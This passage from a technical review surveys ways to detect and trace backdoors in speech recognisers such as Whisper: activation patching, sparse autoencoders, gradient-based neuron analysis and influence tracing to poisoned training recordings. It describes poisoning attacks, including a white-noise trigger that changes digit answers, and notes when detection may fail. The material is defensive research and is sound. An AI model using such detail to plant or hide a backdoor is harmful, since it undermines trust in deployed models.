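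Activation patching also works on speech recognisers. Glazer and colleagues applied it to the 153 recordings on which Whisper had made errors like "white rice" for "white lice". They had no clean version of these recordings, so they copied activations from a run on white noise. For 136 of the recordings (88.9%), patching some component made Whisper write the spoken word. The same was true of 176 of 251 recordings (70.1%) for Qwen2-Audio.

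This is promising for an unknown trigger, because white noise is always available. However, the results do not identify a single source of the error. In Whisper, patches in the encoder corrected 130 recordings and patches in the decoder corrected 126. If 136 is the number corrected by either, then 120 could be corrected from either place. The researchers also tried many components, which makes it more likely that some patch would work by chance. A backdoor study should try the same patches on ordinary transcripts to see how often they change a word when there is no backdoored output to correct.

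Some faults are more localised. Whisper sometimes repeats the same words, and Glazer and colleagues collected 102 recordings prone to this. Replacing the output of cross-attention in the decoder's 23rd layer fixed 76% of cases. Intervening on just one of the decoder's 640 attention heads, in the 18th layer, reduced repetition by 78.1%. A backdoor that makes the decoder write a fixed phrase might also depend on a few heads, but no study in this group tested that.

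Patching every component separately takes many runs. Attribution patching, which Cirillo and colleagues also describe, estimates the effect by multiplying the gradient of the score by the difference between the two sets of activations. Two forward passes and one backward pass cover all components. The estimate assumes the score changes linearly with the activations, so it can badly understate a trigger's effect when the gradient is close to zero. Using the estimate to choose components and then patching those directly is safer.

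### Sparse autoencoders

Activation patching can show that a layer matters without showing what the layer represents. A single neuron is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated sounds. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate these responses. It represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, then reconstructs the activations from those features. In Whisper-small, it expands 768 activation values into 6,144 features, of which 50 are active at a time.

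In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Whisper and on HuBERT, another speech model. Some features responded to recognisable sounds, such as laughter, whispering or environmental noise. When they retrained an autoencoder with a different random seed, more than half of the original features had a close match among the new ones. This is encouraging, but a given feature might not reappear in another run.

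A single concept can also be spread over many features. Erasing one concept required removing 19% to 27% of the 6,144 features, or roughly 1,200 to 1,700. A trigger could be spread out in the same way, so an investigator who finds one feature that responds to a click may have found only part of the backdoor.

The same lead researcher's follow-up, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), tested whether changing features would change the output, with the goal of stopping Whisper from treating noise as speech. A classifier first picked out the features that best predicted this error. Adjusting 25 of them in Whisper-small's last encoder layer lowered the error rate on recordings without speech from 72.63% to 14.11%. In Whisper-large-v3, adjusting ten features in each of two layers lowered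 it from 86.88% to 27.33%.

Reversal can have side effects that weaken it as evidence. Whisper-small's character error rate on one Chinese test set rose from 21.96% to 79.01%. Adjusting 25 features in its first layer instead cut the error on noise to 0.89%, but raised the word error rate on clean English to 124%, so the recogniser no longer worked. If changing some features removes "I AM HACKED" from a transcript, the investigator needs to check that the model can still transcribe ordinary speech before concluding that those features carried the backdoor.

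The method has not been tested on a backdoored recogniser. It would need several recordings that produce the suspicious output, so that a classifier could compare them with normal ones. Cirillo and colleagues also point out that an autoencoder may have no feature for the concept of interest. This seems especially likely for a trigger that never occurs in the autoencoder's training audio.

### Neurons with large gradients

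Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, looked for neurons that contribute to a backdoor. Despite the title, their models were keyword classifiers. They set each neuron's weights to zero and measured how much worse the network became at recognising clean words and at giving the attacker's answer for triggered recordings. Some neurons helped only with clean words, some only with the backdoor, some with both, and some with neither.

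The researchers then computed the gradients of the network's error on 50 clean recordings. For most recordings, neurons that helped with the backdoor had larger gradients than those that helped only with clean words. The researchers needed the trigger to sort the neurons but not to measure the gradients, so large gradients could in principle help identify suspicious neurons when the trigger is unknown. The published plots cover two attacks on one type of network. Some neurons in a clean network presumably also have larger gradients than others, so a large gradient is at most a reason to investigate further.

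Zhou and colleagues used the observation to repair networks instead of diagnosing them. They fine-tuned each backdoored network on 5% of the clean training data, with a penalty on large gradients:

loss = *L* + *λ*‖∇*L*‖,

where *L* is the ordinary classification loss, ∇*L* is its gradient with respect to the network's weights, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In a residual network that recognises ten words, this lowered the average attack success rate from 91.72% to 9.73%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.54% to 90.40%. It worked less well in a small convolutional network, where the attacks still succeeded 32.17% of the time on average.

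An investigator can also examine a suspicious recording by comparing the network's answers to it and to other recordings before and after the repair. If only the suspicious recording's answer changes, a backdoor becomes more likely. But the comparison doesn't show what the trigger was, and some answers will change because the repaired network is less accurate.

### Tracing the output to training recordings

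Tracing the influence of training data comes closest to revealing an unknown trigger, if the investigator has that data. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* starts from the idea that a few poisoned recordings must have an unusually strong influence to change an answer. The method saves the network at several points during training. At each point, it computes two gradients with respect to the network's weights, one for a training recording and one for the suspicious recording paired with the answer the network gave. If the gradients point in similar directions, learning from the training recording pushed the network towards that answer.

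Earlier methods multiplied the gradients without adjusting for their lengths, which gave low scores to recordings that the network had already learned well. Suppose the suspicious recording's gradient has a length of 1. A poisoned recording's gradient points in the same direction but has a length of only 0.01, while a difficult clean recording's gradient has a length of 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the suspicious recording's gradient. The products are 0.01 and 0.1, so the clean recording appears more influential. Dividing by the lengths gives 1 and 0.1, which ranks the poisoned recording first.

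The researchers tested this on a network that recognises spoken digits. A short burst of white noise at the start of a recording made the network answer with the next digit, so a spoken "four" became "five". Starting from one triggered recording, they removed the most influential training recordings, retrained the network and repeated the process until the answer changed. This removed 98.4% of the poisoned recordings and only 0.07% of the clean ones. Accuracy on clean digits did not fall.

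The success rate for the starting recording was bound to reach zero, because the procedure continued until it did. The fall in the overall attack success rate, from 100% to 4.7%, is more convincing because it includes other triggered recordings. It shows that the influential recordings were responsible for the backdoor and not just for one answer.

The method can also pick out suspicious recordings by looking for an unusual number of highly influential training examples. It did this almost perfectly for the digit backdoor. But it may fail if the attack uses very few poisoned recordings, or so many (the researchers give 10% of the data as an example) that they no longer stand out. Zhou and colleagues poisoned 10% of their training data and Wang and colleagues 20%, so the method might not work on their models.

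Most people who download a model cannot get its training data. An investigator who can should listen to the recordings that the method identifies. If they all begin with the same burst of noise or share the same echo, that feature is a candidate trigger. The investigator can then remove it from the suspicious recording to test whether it is necessary, and add it to ordinary recordings to test whether it is sufficient.
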